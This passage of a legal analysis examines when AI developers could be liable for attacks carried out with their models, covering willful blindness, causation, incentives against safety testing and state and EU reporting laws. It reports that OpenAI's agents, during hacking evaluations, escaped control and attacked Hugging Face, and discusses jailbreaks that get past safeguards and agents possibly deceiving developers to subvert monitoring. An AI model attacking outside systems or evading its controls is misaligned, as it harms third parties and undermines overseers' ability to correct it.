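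Two suits against OpenAI make broadly similar allegations, though they concern users' mental health rather than hacking. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. The *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, alleges an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". Both allege that the motive was a rush to market. That would support recklessness or negligence, but to prove willful blindness the claimants would need evidence that somebody cut the testing to avoid learning the results.

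If a claimant proved willful blindness, the court would treat the company as knowing that its model had the dangerous capability. This would add little to a case against a developer that publishes its results, because such a developer already knows about the capability. It also would not show that the company knew about the attacker.

The finding would be more useful in a claim about what the company had told people. If it had assured customers that the model could not control hospital equipment, willful blindness could help prove fraud. The federal statute in the SAIC case explicitly covers deliberate ignorance. Under that statute, a developer could owe three times the government's loss if it sold the model to a federal agency under a contract that made disclosing such capabilities a material condition.

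It would be simpler for the patient to argue that a careful company would have finished the test. If she seeks punitive damages, she could also cite the executive's reason for cancelling it as evidence of conscious disregard.

### Releasing with safeguards known to fail

If a test team finds that one prompt reliably gets past every safeguard, and the company releases the model anyway, the company has actual knowledge of the weakness. Ford was in a similar position when it sold the Pinto after the crash tests. A plaintiff harmed through that weakness would not have to prove willful blindness.

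Every safeguard fails sometimes, so it matters a great deal how badly it fails. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, about one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, but the company had other layers of safeguards behind them. Knowing that one layer is imperfect is very different from knowing that a single prompt defeats every layer. Releasing a model with the second kind of flaw, when it would have been easy to fix, looks reckless.

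Aiding and abetting would still fit poorly, because the company doesn't know who will use the prompt. Willful blindness could matter if the executives had expected bad results and told the test team not to report them. The company would know about the weakness through its testers, but the instruction could show that the executives were personally at fault, which matters for punitive damages in California.

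### Continuing to serve a reported attacker

eBay won largely because it acted on the reports it received. Suppose a hospital tells a developer that a certain account is attacking its network. Staff check the logs, see that the hospital is right and leave the account open. The developer now has the specific, current knowledge that Tiffany could not show eBay had, and the attack continues partly because of its own choice. Even people who think general knowledge is never enough would find the developer at fault.

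If a manager believes a report of a particular attack and orders staff not to open the logs, she is willfully blind to that attack, not just to a general danger. If the report sits unread, the company is probably negligent, and perhaps reckless if it knew such reports were going unread.

A similar dispute, about a stalker rather than a hacker, is already in court. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing as Doe says that OpenAI called her report of a user's abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Her claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn, none of which requires her to prove that OpenAI wanted to help him.

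SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that seven families of people killed in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have sued OpenAI over the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Troubling conversations give a developer specific knowledge only if someone at the company knew about them.

Aiding and abetting is at least arguable once the developer knows about a particular attack. Under Sotomayor's approach in *Cox*, that knowledge could sometimes prove intent. Just Security concludes that in criminal cases knowledge is generally insufficient "even when combined with indifference or assistance". A prosecutor would want evidence of why the developer kept the attacker's account open, such as an email saying the attacker was a good customer.

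### Releasing again after repeated misuse

A developer whose earlier models helped criminals extort hospitals has actual knowledge of those attacks. Its beliefs about its next model are predictions, however well founded, and willful blindness does not extend to future events. A patient harmed in a later attack would rely on the earlier ones to show that hers was foreseeable and that the developer knew which safeguards had failed.

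California is making a related argument about OpenAI's internal use of its models. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no less careful than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that the Hugging Face attack was unforeseeable.

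The number of incidents is weak evidence of fault by itself, like the percentage of fake jewellery on eBay. Eighty minor escapes with eighty different causes, each fixed promptly, might reflect careful testing, while three serious escapes through the same unrepaired flaw would be much stronger evidence of fault. In a case about a released model, the patient's best evidence would be that criminals had used one technique against several models in a row and that the developer had released the next model without blocking it.

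A developer can also gain specific knowledge from repeated misuse, if it recognises the people involved. A developer that bans an extortionist from one model and knowingly lets him open an account for the next has much the same knowledge as one that ignores a hospital's report.

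## Whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation

A developer may not be liable in negligence to an injured patient, even if it knows exactly which account is attacking the hospital, if the attacker would have got in without the developer's model. Knowledge helps to prove carelessness, but the patient must also prove that the carelessness caused her injury. Factual cause depends on whether the attack would have succeeded if the developer had withheld the model or released it with better safeguards. Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct, and a developer would argue that the criminal's free choice breaks that connection.

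### When a crime is the risk that made the conduct careless

Suppose a landlord leaves the front-door lock broken for months, and a burglar walks in and beats a tenant. The burglar chose to do it, but the lock was there to keep burglars out, so it would be odd if his crime excused the landlord. Now suppose the landlord leaves a ladder in a dark hallway, and a visitor picks it up and hits a tenant with it. The landlord has a much better defence here, because leaving the ladder there was careless only in that somebody might trip over it, not because a visitor might use it as a weapon.

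The American Law Institute's two *Restatements* draw this distinction. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, as Ramakrishnan summarises it, a crime does not prevent liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. When someone else's independent act also caused the harm, section 34 of the *Restatement (Third)* limits the defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

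Under either section, a court would need to identify why the release was careless. If the developer left a known jailbreak open, the danger was that criminals would use it to hack, and that is what happened in the attack on the hospital. If the developer's only fault was failing to test the model's medical advice, the attack is unrelated to that fault.

Both sections apply only if the risk of crime made the defendant negligent, so they are of little use to a claimant who cannot persuade a judge of that. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, for example, cited section 449 and lost.

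### Fertiliser and bombs

In 1995, bombers used ammonium nitrate to destroy a federal building in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI, the company they said had made the ammonium nitrate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc* (Russell, 1996), the court dismissed the suit without a trial. Under Oklahoma law, a later act cuts off liability if it was independent of the defendant's conduct, enough by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable.

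The victims alleged that ICI had sold an explosive grade of ammonium nitrate labelled as fertiliser, without an additive that would have stopped it from exploding. A speaker at an industry symposium in the early 1970s, which ICI employees attended, had raised the danger of malicious use. The victims also said the bombers were unsophisticated and could not have obtained enough explosive force from any other unrestricted product.

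Russell assumed all of this was true. He accepted that ICI could have foreseen that terrorists might make a bomb from its product, but did not think this general possibility made the attack reasonably foreseeable. He also held that even if the product made the crime possible, the bombers' own acts were adequate to cause the injuries. This last step is hard to follow, since on the victims' account the bombers could not have carried out the attack without the product. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998.

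ICI's misleading label helped its defence. Russell thought the company had much less reason to expect a bombing when it sold the product as fertiliser through a farmers' cooperative in Kansas than if it had sold it as explosive-grade material in New York or Washington. By this reasoning, an AI developer that announces that its model has Critical hacking capability has more reason to expect an attack, because it has openly identified its product as dangerous.

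The fertiliser manufacturers also won the case over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, alleged that a process patented in 1968 would have made ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-explosive at nominal extra cost. The trial judge said he could not believe a jury would deny recovery on those facts, but he dismissed the case. On appeal, Roth (1999), in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, agreed that the manufacturers owed no duty and that the terrorists' acts had broken the chain of causation.

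Some of Roth's reasons apply to AI better than others. The fertiliser was harmless until the terrorists combined it with other chemicals, and bombing had nothing to do with its purpose. A model that writes working attacks needs no such ingredients, and legitimate security testers want the same output. The manufacturers had no control over the fertiliser once they had sold it. Developers likewise have no control over an open-weight model once they have released it, but they do control a model they host. The court also saw the bombing as a remote possibility, because the earlier incidents were few and scattered over decades. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have repeatedly caught people misusing their models.

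Judge Hoeveler agreed with the result but warned that both bombing decisions rested largely on the crime being unforeseeable, which he called "a slender and temporal reed". He left open whether experience and a failure to use available safeguards would eventually create new duties for manufacturers.

An AI developer could still win on proximate cause, because judges use it partly to keep liability fair. A judge who fears that one flaw in popular software could bankrupt a developer may decide that liability should stop at the hacker's choice to attack.

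Juries may decide that an attacker's crime does not break the chain of causation. In a separate suit over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority and 32% on the terrorists, according to JURIST's *New York court hears appeal on liability for 1993 World Trade Center attack* (2011). New York's highest court later threw out that verdict because it found the Port Authority had governmental immunity, not because the terrorists had broken the chain.

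Courts are also stricter about some dangerous materials. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognised that whoever possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and use in a killing. He applies the case to a developer that lets somebody steal a dangerous model. The case is less helpful against a developer that releases a model deliberately, but it shows that a criminal's choice need not rule out liability when the thing he uses is dangerous enough.

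### Would the attack have happened anyway?

Even if the crime does not break the chain, the patient has to show that the developer's fault made a difference. Suppose criminals use a new model in 50 successful attacks on hospitals. With only older models and ordinary hacking tools, they would have carried out 40 of those attacks. If the developer had released the new model with better safeguards, the criminals would have carried out 44. The marginal contribution of the developer's fault is therefore 10 attacks if the patient says the model should not have been released at all, and 6 if the patient says it should have had better safeguards.

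| Alleged fault | Attacks that would have happened anyway | Extra attacks | Chance that the fault caused a given attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model at all | 40 | 10 | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| Releasing it with weak safeguards | 44 | 6 | 6 of 50, or 12% |

A claimant normally has to show that the fault more likely than not caused her harm. On these figures alone, all 50 victims would lose, although the release caused ten attacks. If the release had raised the total from 40 to 100, the chance that it caused any particular attack would be 60%. All 100 victims could then prove factual cause, including the 40 whom criminals would have attacked anyway. A court could avoid both results by awarding each victim a share of her loss, as some courts do when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Extending that approach to cybercrime would be a large step.

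Evidence about the particular attacker can matter more than these averages. If the developer's logs show that a beginner had the model write the whole attack, he probably could not have done it without the model. An experienced team that used the model to save time might well have succeeded anyway.

OpenAI thought in 2025 that attackers used AI mainly to save time, but saving time can still lead to more victims. If a criminal could attack five organisations by hand but attacks 17 with AI, the model accounts for 12 of the victims, even if nobody can tell which 12.

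Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how many more real attacks succeed because of a particular model. The closest evidence is that Astra far outperformed its predecessor in tests, which suggests the older model would have been a poor substitute against some difficult targets. The tests are much weaker evidence of what attackers could do through an ordinary account with safeguards on, and they don't show how often skilled criminals would have succeeded without AI. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's view that models can find and exploit flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". If that is right, models add most to what unskilled attackers can do.

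A developer can also argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model. This argument is weak for the first model to reach a new level of ability and gets stronger as others catch up. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra. If a criminal could have used either equally well, each company could argue that the other's model would have served the same purpose, and a literal reading of the but-for test would excuse both.

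A developer may argue that its model didn't cause the harm because the criminal could have used another developer's model instead. Courts reject similar reasoning when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and they treat both fires as causes. The comparison is imperfect because the criminal never used the second model. Even so, a judge might be reluctant to excuse one careless developer because another was ready to be equally careless. The developer's argument is better if the alternative was an ordinary security tool that nobody was at fault for supplying.

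### When courts relax the proof

Courts sometimes let a claimant rely on an inference when she cannot prove what would have happened otherwise. Calabresi (1998) allowed this in *Zuchowicz v. United States*. Patricia Zuchowicz received a prescription from a naval hospital with instructions to take twice the maximum dose of the drug Danocrine. She took it for a month and developed a rare, fatal lung disease. The government admitted negligence but disputed causation, and so few women had taken such a dose that nobody could produce statistics on its effects.

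Zuchowicz's husband had to show that Danocrine caused the disease and that it did so because of the overdose, rather than as it might have at a normal dose. A lung specialist linked the disease to the drug by ruling out other known causes and pointing to the timing. Calabresi held that the trial judge could infer that the overdose was responsible, because regulators limit doses to prevent such harm. He compared the case to a night-time collision involving a vehicle without lights, where the negligent driver has to show that the missing lights made no difference, for instance because there was a full moon.

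In the hospital case, the patient would have to prove that the attacker used the developer's model. If she also proved that the developer had carelessly left a jailbreak open, a jury could infer that the attack would not have happened without the jailbreak. The developer would then have to produce evidence for its claim that the attacker could have used similar tools instead.

Abraham (2013) considers *Zuchowicz* the most salient and provocative case of its kind, and other courts may not go as far. The specialist had also testified that the overdose in particular was responsible, so the court did not rely on the inference alone. But Ramakrishnan finds similar leniency elsewhere. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The shipowner had to pay full damages, even though a search might well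 have failed.

Judges may be less willing to find that a precaution would have prevented the harm when the criminal was determined. The Port Authority also argued that the fertiliser manufacturers should have warned dealers to check their customers. Roth refused to presume that this would have stopped terrorists who had gone to elaborate lengths. An AI developer could make the same argument about well-funded state hackers, but it would be less convincing about an opportunist who gave up on other targets when they proved difficult.

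### Tracing an attack to an open-weight model

*Zuchowicz* does not help a patient who cannot show which model the attacker used. A hosted model's logs may show this, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has no logs. As Ramakrishnan points out, the need to prove causation can therefore give a developer an incentive to choose the riskier form of release.

The effect could be large. In this invented example, an open-weight release causes twice as much harm as a hosted one, but far fewer victims can trace the harm.

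| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | $100 million | $200 million |
| Share of the harm that victims can trace | 80% | 20% |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $80 million | $40 million |
| Chance that a jury finds the release negligent | 30% | 90% |
| Expected payment under negligence | $24 million | $36 million |

Under strict liability, the more harmful release costs the developer half as much as the less harmful one. A negligence rule can reverse this, because a jury may blame the developer for choosing the riskier release without a good reason. But if the chance of a negligence finding for the open-weight release were 50% instead of 90%, the expected payment would drop to $20 million, and the open-weight release would again be cheaper.

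In litigation over DES, a drug that many companies sold, some courts let claimants who could not identify the manufacturer recover from companies in proportion to their market share. This approach would be harder to apply to open-weight models, which differ in ability and may have no sales to measure. Download counts would be a poor substitute because they do not show which models criminals use.

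### Whether a jailbreak excuses the developer

A developer might compare a jailbreak to removing the safety guard from a machine. Roth describes how New York and New Jersey treat such cases differently. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court refused to hold a manufacturer liable after somebody removed the guards, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a judge applying New York law found no duty to design Tylenol capsules that a poisoner could not tamper with, although somebody had tampered with the capsules in the same way four years before the poisoning in this case.

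In New Jersey, a manufacturer can be liable for an alteration it could have foreseen and prevented. Even there, a heater manufacturer won on proximate cause in a case where a purchaser had removed the safety valves.

New York's rule fits a hosted model badly. It applies when somebody substantially changes a product after it has left the manufacturer's control. A hosted model stays under the developer's control, and a user who jailbreaks it changes the prompt, not the model. Also, a machine guard mainly prevents accidents, while a model's refusals are meant to stop deliberate misuse, much as the landlord's lock is meant to stop burglars. If the refusals were carelessly weak, the jailbreak is what the developer had to guard against. If the developer took reasonable care and the attacker found a new trick, the patient's claim fails because the developer was not negligent, whether or not the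 jailbreak broke the chain of causation.

*Elsroth* is a better precedent for developers because it concerned deliberate crime. But according to Ramakrishnan, recent statutes in California and New York require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against certain serious harms, including harms from human misuse. In the Oklahoma City case, by contrast, Russell found that Congress had chosen not to regulate ammonium nitrate on its own as an explosive. The AI statutes address catastrophes, so they only indirectly support a claim by the victim of an attack on one hospital.

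Retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals alters it after it has left the developer's control. New York's rule would therefore favour the developer. In New Jersey, the patient could argue that the alteration was foreseeable, but the developer could have prevented it only by keeping the weights private. She would therefore have to argue that publishing them was careless because people would remove the refusals. Under section 34, a court that accepted this argument would treat the removal as part of the risk that made publication careless.

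*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes making it an offence for users to knowingly bypass an AI agent's guardrails. Such a law would make the user's guilt clearer, but it would not necessarily excuse the developer, since a court can hold both responsible.

### When the model itself acts

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any outside criminal telling them to. In such a case, the developer cannot say that another person's free choice broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that the law does not treat an AI agent as a person or as capable of a guilty mind, so there is little reason to compare the agent's action to the burglar's rather than to an animal's escape through a broken fence.

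Responsibility can still be unclear when a customer gives the agent a lawful task and it commits a crime to finish the job. The customer may say that he never asked for a crime, and the developer may say that it could not have predicted one. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Another person's choice can also re-enter the chain of causation if the agent hires people online to carry out part of its plan. Anyone who knowingly helps with the crime is an ordinary wrongdoer, unlike someone who thinks he is delivering a harmless parcel.

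The link between a developer's conduct and the harm is more direct when the developer is testing its own agents, because there is no customer to share the blame. If it was careless to test agents on hacking without isolating them properly, an attack on an outside company is the risk that made the test careless. The attacked company would still have to prove that better isolation would have prevented the attack. That should usually be easier than proving what a criminal would have done without a particular model, because an agent with no outside connection cannot break into another company's network.

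## Whether using test results as evidence discourages testing

An injured patient would look for much of her evidence of fault and causation in the developer's test results, logs and internal reports. A company that expects those records to be used in court has a reason to create fewer of them. This incentive is the main policy objection to treating a known capability as notice of harm, because a developer that never finds out what its model can do seems to be in the best legal position.

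### How the incentive works

Bad test results hurt a company even without a lawsuit, because they alarm customers and attract scrutiny. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued adds to the harm. A record of the risk can help a claimant prove that the product caused her injury. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that has found something worrying therefore has a reason not to investigate further. The same record might help it show that it was careful, but it cannot know before running a test whether the results will be good.

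The argument comes from litigation over toxic substances. Somebody who blames a chemical for her cancer has to show that the chemical can cause that cancer, and the manufacturer is often in the best position to find out. Ramakrishnan cites two legal scholars who wrote about this in 1997. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* was about the perverse incentives the causation rule creates. Margaret Berger explained why a company could rationally decide that testing and disclosure were against its interests.

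Ramakrishnan suspects the incentive is stronger for AI. Manufacturers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods answer to federal agencies that can demand tests, reports or recalls, and he sees no comparable regime for AI developers. He does not assume these companies care only about money, but he thinks it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

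Whether the incentive changes a company's decision depends heavily on the cost of fixing the problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a weakness that would cause $100 million of harm, and a $1 million test would certainly reveal it. If the company doesn't test, it can expect to pay $15 million on average, because victims prove their case 30% of the time when the harm occurs. If it tests and finds the weakness, it will make the repair, because a jury that learned of a knowing release would probably add punitive damages.

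| | Repair costs $10 million | Repair costs $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected cost without the test | $15 million | $15 million |
| Company's expected cost with the test and any repair | $6 million | $31 million |
| Expected harm to victims without the test | $50 million | $50 million |

The company tests when a repair would be cheap but prefers not to know when it would be expensive, even though an expected $31 million of spending would prevent an expected $50 million of harm. The incentive to avoid testing is therefore likely to be weak for a jailbreak that a new classifier can block, and strong when the only remedy is to delay or withhold the model.

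### What evidence there is

Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and cites no measurement of how much testing companies gave up because of liability, in toxic substances or any other industry. An empirical study he cites, Conor Dwyer Reynolds's 2016 article on car recalls, found that private litigators play a direct investigatory role in starting recalls. They hire engineers to examine a design because they have to prove it is defective. Lawsuits can therefore produce safety information as well as suppress it, but the study does not measure how much more carmakers would have tested if nobody could sue them.

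Organisations also avoid bad news for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so keeping test results out of court would not necessarily stop them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

In AI, the best evidence of this incentive is the advice lawyers give their clients. In their guide *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledge that companies have a reason not to document tests that might later count against them. They advise that it is safest to disclose nothing from such tests to regulators or the public, or as little as possible.

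In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave outside investigators access, but according to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. The limit may reflect concern about liability, since a court would ask the same question, but the company may have had other reasons for it.

Still, the largest developers do test their models and publish many of their results. OpenAI reported Astra's browser and operating-system attacks in detail even though tort law already applied to the company. Developers have reason to measure hacking ability because their safety policies require it and customers pay for models that are good with code. Outsiders such as the AI Security Institute can also test a model, so a developer that avoided testing could not count on a dangerous capability going undiscovered.

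The incentive to avoid testing is more worrying for tests of safeguards. A report that one prompt defeats every layer of protection is among the most useful results a safety team can produce, but it is also among the most damaging evidence a claimant can show a jury. Models that a company uses only internally are another concern, because outsiders can't test them without the company's permission.

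### Penalties for not looking

Supporters of the notice argument can reply that a company can still be liable if it avoids testing. A court may treat a willfully blind company as if it knew what it avoided learning, and under negligence law a company can also be liable for dangers it should have known about.

Willful blindness covers only the more blatant cases of avoiding tests. Cancelling a scheduled test is the kind of deliberate step that *Global-Tech* requires, and it tends to leave evidence in emails. If nobody ever planned the test, there may be no such step to prove, and the company resembles Janis, the landlord who never drove past his house. An executive who wanted to stay ignorant would therefore be safer never scheduling the test than cancelling it later.

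Constructive knowledge covers more cases because a claimant need not prove why the company failed to test. But she must still show what a test would have found, and that the result would have changed the release. Constructive knowledge is also a poor basis for punitive damages, which usually require that the company actually knew of the risk. A developer that released a model after testing revealed the risk may therefore owe much more than one that didn't test, which will often owe only compensation.

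That gap matters less if victims of an untested model have a good chance of winning. In the example above, raising their chance from 30% to 70% would increase the company's expected payment to $35 million. Testing and repairing, at $31 million, would then be cheaper even with the expensive repair. Courts could raise victims' chances by drawing inferences against a company that skipped an obvious test, much as the court in *Zuchowicz* did against the hospital that prescribed an overdose.

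Legislatures could also increase developers' liability for failing to look for problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages if a developer wrongfully injured someone and did not take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. He would consider the same penalty for a developer that had not hired competent, independent evaluators. After certain catastrophes, the developer's officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire them. Another option is a penalty for leaving out a safety precaution that a comparable developer used.

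These penalties would not require proof of what anyone believed, so they could apply even if nobody had planned to run the missing test. However, they apply only after a victim wins her case, and missing tests make cases harder to win. Doubling the damages in the example would bring the company's expected payment to $30 million, just below the cost of testing and repairing, and tripling them would bring it to $45 million. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such changes can adequately counteract the incentive not to test.

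### Whether diligence protects the company

A careful company can use its tests in its own defence. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability. American courts judge a company by reasonable practice, which may be stricter than what its competitors do. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner was found to have breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A developer that follows a recognised safety standard has a better defence against such a claim than one that can only show its competitors were equally careless.

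Their evidence for the benefits of documentation comes mainly from nuclear power. Researchers who worked with judges, attorneys and insurers reported that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance and financing. This shows what professionals expect, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of verdicts. But AI developers seem to share the expectation. In its formal answer to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI relies on the testing it did before releasing the model.

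Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence rule, a company's general counsel can tell executives that thorough tests and safeguards offer some protection against ruinous damages. The lawyer can't make that argument where the company must pay regardless of care. Slabe's proposed crime of failing to prevent harm would give the lawyer a stronger argument, because the company would have to prove that it took precautions, which would be very hard to do without records.

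All this helps a company whose tests go well, or one that acts on bad results. It does little for a company that finds a serious weakness, cannot afford to fix it and wants to release the model anyway. Such a company should lose in court if the harm occurs, but it can often foresee this, and the easiest way to avoid that outcome is not to run the test.

### Protecting what testers find

Another approach is to keep some test results away from claimants. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. Eichen and colleagues think privilege would probably cover red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, if lawyers direct the work in order to advise on specific laws and the company keeps the results confidential. They acknowledge that no court has ruled on the question.

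To decide whether a communication is privileged, most courts consider whether its main purpose was legal or commercial. After a breach of its customer data, the retailer Target ran one investigation for business reasons and another under outside lawyers, and the court treated the second as privileged. Eichen and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI, ideally with a different team for each part.

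Legal privilege would not shield much of the important evidence in a case about a model's release. A developer tests hacking ability because its own safety policy requires it, so a judge would probably see the testing as ordinary business rather than legal work. Disclosing even a summary can also waive privilege for the underlying report, and the large developers publish summaries in their system cards. Privilege also doesn't cover the facts themselves, so a claimant's lawyers can question employees under oath about what the model could do, even if the employees learned it only from a privileged document.

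Privilege can also make models less safe. To preserve it, a company has to restrict a report to the people who need it for the legal work, which can keep a finding from engineers who could have used it. Secrecy also encourages testing more than it encourages repair. Suppose the company in the example tests under privilege, finds the weakness and keeps the result secret. If victims still win only 30% of the time, releasing the model unrepaired costs the company an expected $30 million, while the repair costs $60 million.

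In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a safety measure that the defendant took after her injury to prove negligence or a defect. She can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the measure was feasible if the defendant disputes that. States have their own versions of the rule. So a person harmed through a jailbreak generally could not use a classifier that the developer added a week later to prove that the developer had been careless about its earlier safeguards.

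Federal Rule of Evidence 407 removes a reason to delay repairs, but it offers little protection to testing. It does not apply to tests done before the injury, and federal courts have generally not extended it to a company's analysis of an accident. It also protects repairs only in suits over injuries that happened before the repairs were made. If a developer added a classifier after one injury and later removed or weakened it, somebody hurt after that could use the original classifier as evidence.

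A safe harbour protects a company that reports a problem. The EU already has the mildest version, under which reporting a serious incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, discusses a stronger version. The EU could protect AI developers that report incidents from sanctions, as aviation regulators do for people who report them, or at least treat those developers as acting in good faith. Kierans and colleagues would borrow a liability cap from nuclear power to reward developers that adopt rigorous safety standards. They accept that a cap would not limit the harm itself.

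A company protected only from a regulator's fines would still fear private lawsuits. Extending the protection to those lawsuits would produce better information but weaken victims' claims. A compromise would keep the report itself out of court, which would deprive claimants of a convenient document but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Reporting would then add little to the company's legal risk.

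### What the law already requires

A legal duty would take away a company's choice about whether to test, and Ramakrishnan concludes that nothing weaker would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and government officials or independent experts to check that they do it properly. How well the duty works depends on how much testing it requires, since a company could otherwise comply with one easy test.

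California's law has no such minimum. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies most of its duties to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds and responds to them. With every new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

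Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could lawfully announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. LawAI notes that the internal-use summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less. A transparency law without minimum standards can therefore discourage testing, much as a lawsuit can.

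New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation had compared it favourably with California's SB 53 because the version legislators first passed required reasonable safety protocols. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed that text and replaced it with one very close to California's. The new version is still stricter about reporting incidents, giving developers 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovery.

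The EU AI Act comes closest to a real duty to test. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. According to Kierans and colleagues, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class. LawAI adds that under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, developers are expected to report what a model can do when testers draw out its full abilities.

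| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test? | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides | Yes, including adversarial testing |
| When must it report a serious incident? | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
| Can a victim sue under the law itself? | No | No | No |
| Does the law preserve other claims? | Yes, expressly | Yes, expressly | Other EU and national laws provide them |

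Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and states that the act creates no private right of action. SB 53 lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation for warning about a danger, but it gives the patient in the hospital case no right to sue.

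She could still use these laws to build a negligence claim. A published summary of test results is the company's own statement, and courts generally admit such statements against the party that made them. SB 53 has no rule against using a filing in court. Both state laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so she could not get them from the state that way. That exemption does not obviously stop her from demanding the company's copy once she has sued. SB 53 also requires a company that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

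One provision of SB 53 could matter for punitive damages. It requires large developers to give their risk staff an anonymous channel for warnings, and to share those warnings with officers and directors at least once a quarter. California allows punitive damages against a company only if someone at roughly that level was at fault, and directors who had received a warning would find it much harder to claim that they weren't told.

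The state laws fit the hospital attack poorly in other ways. They define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. They cover cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A developer could arguably comply in full without testing how much its model helps an ordinary criminal. The European definition of a serious incident is broader because it includes serious harm to one person's health, even if the model led to it only indirectly.

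In Europe, a breach of the AI Act might also help the patient, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective. Courts have yet to decide whether the duty to evaluate a model is such a rule. A serious-incident report is not an admission, so it would help her less than its name suggests, but the facts in it could still be admissible.

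Developers have some reason to fear that what they tell officials will be used against them in court. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on what OpenAI allegedly told state officials about losing control of its agents. Whatever the suit's merits, it might well lead company lawyers to advise telling officials less in future.

### Why the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable

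OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face attack to any American state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four categories in that definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

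The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the test condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. They were less sure about deception, since the agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to establish, because the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

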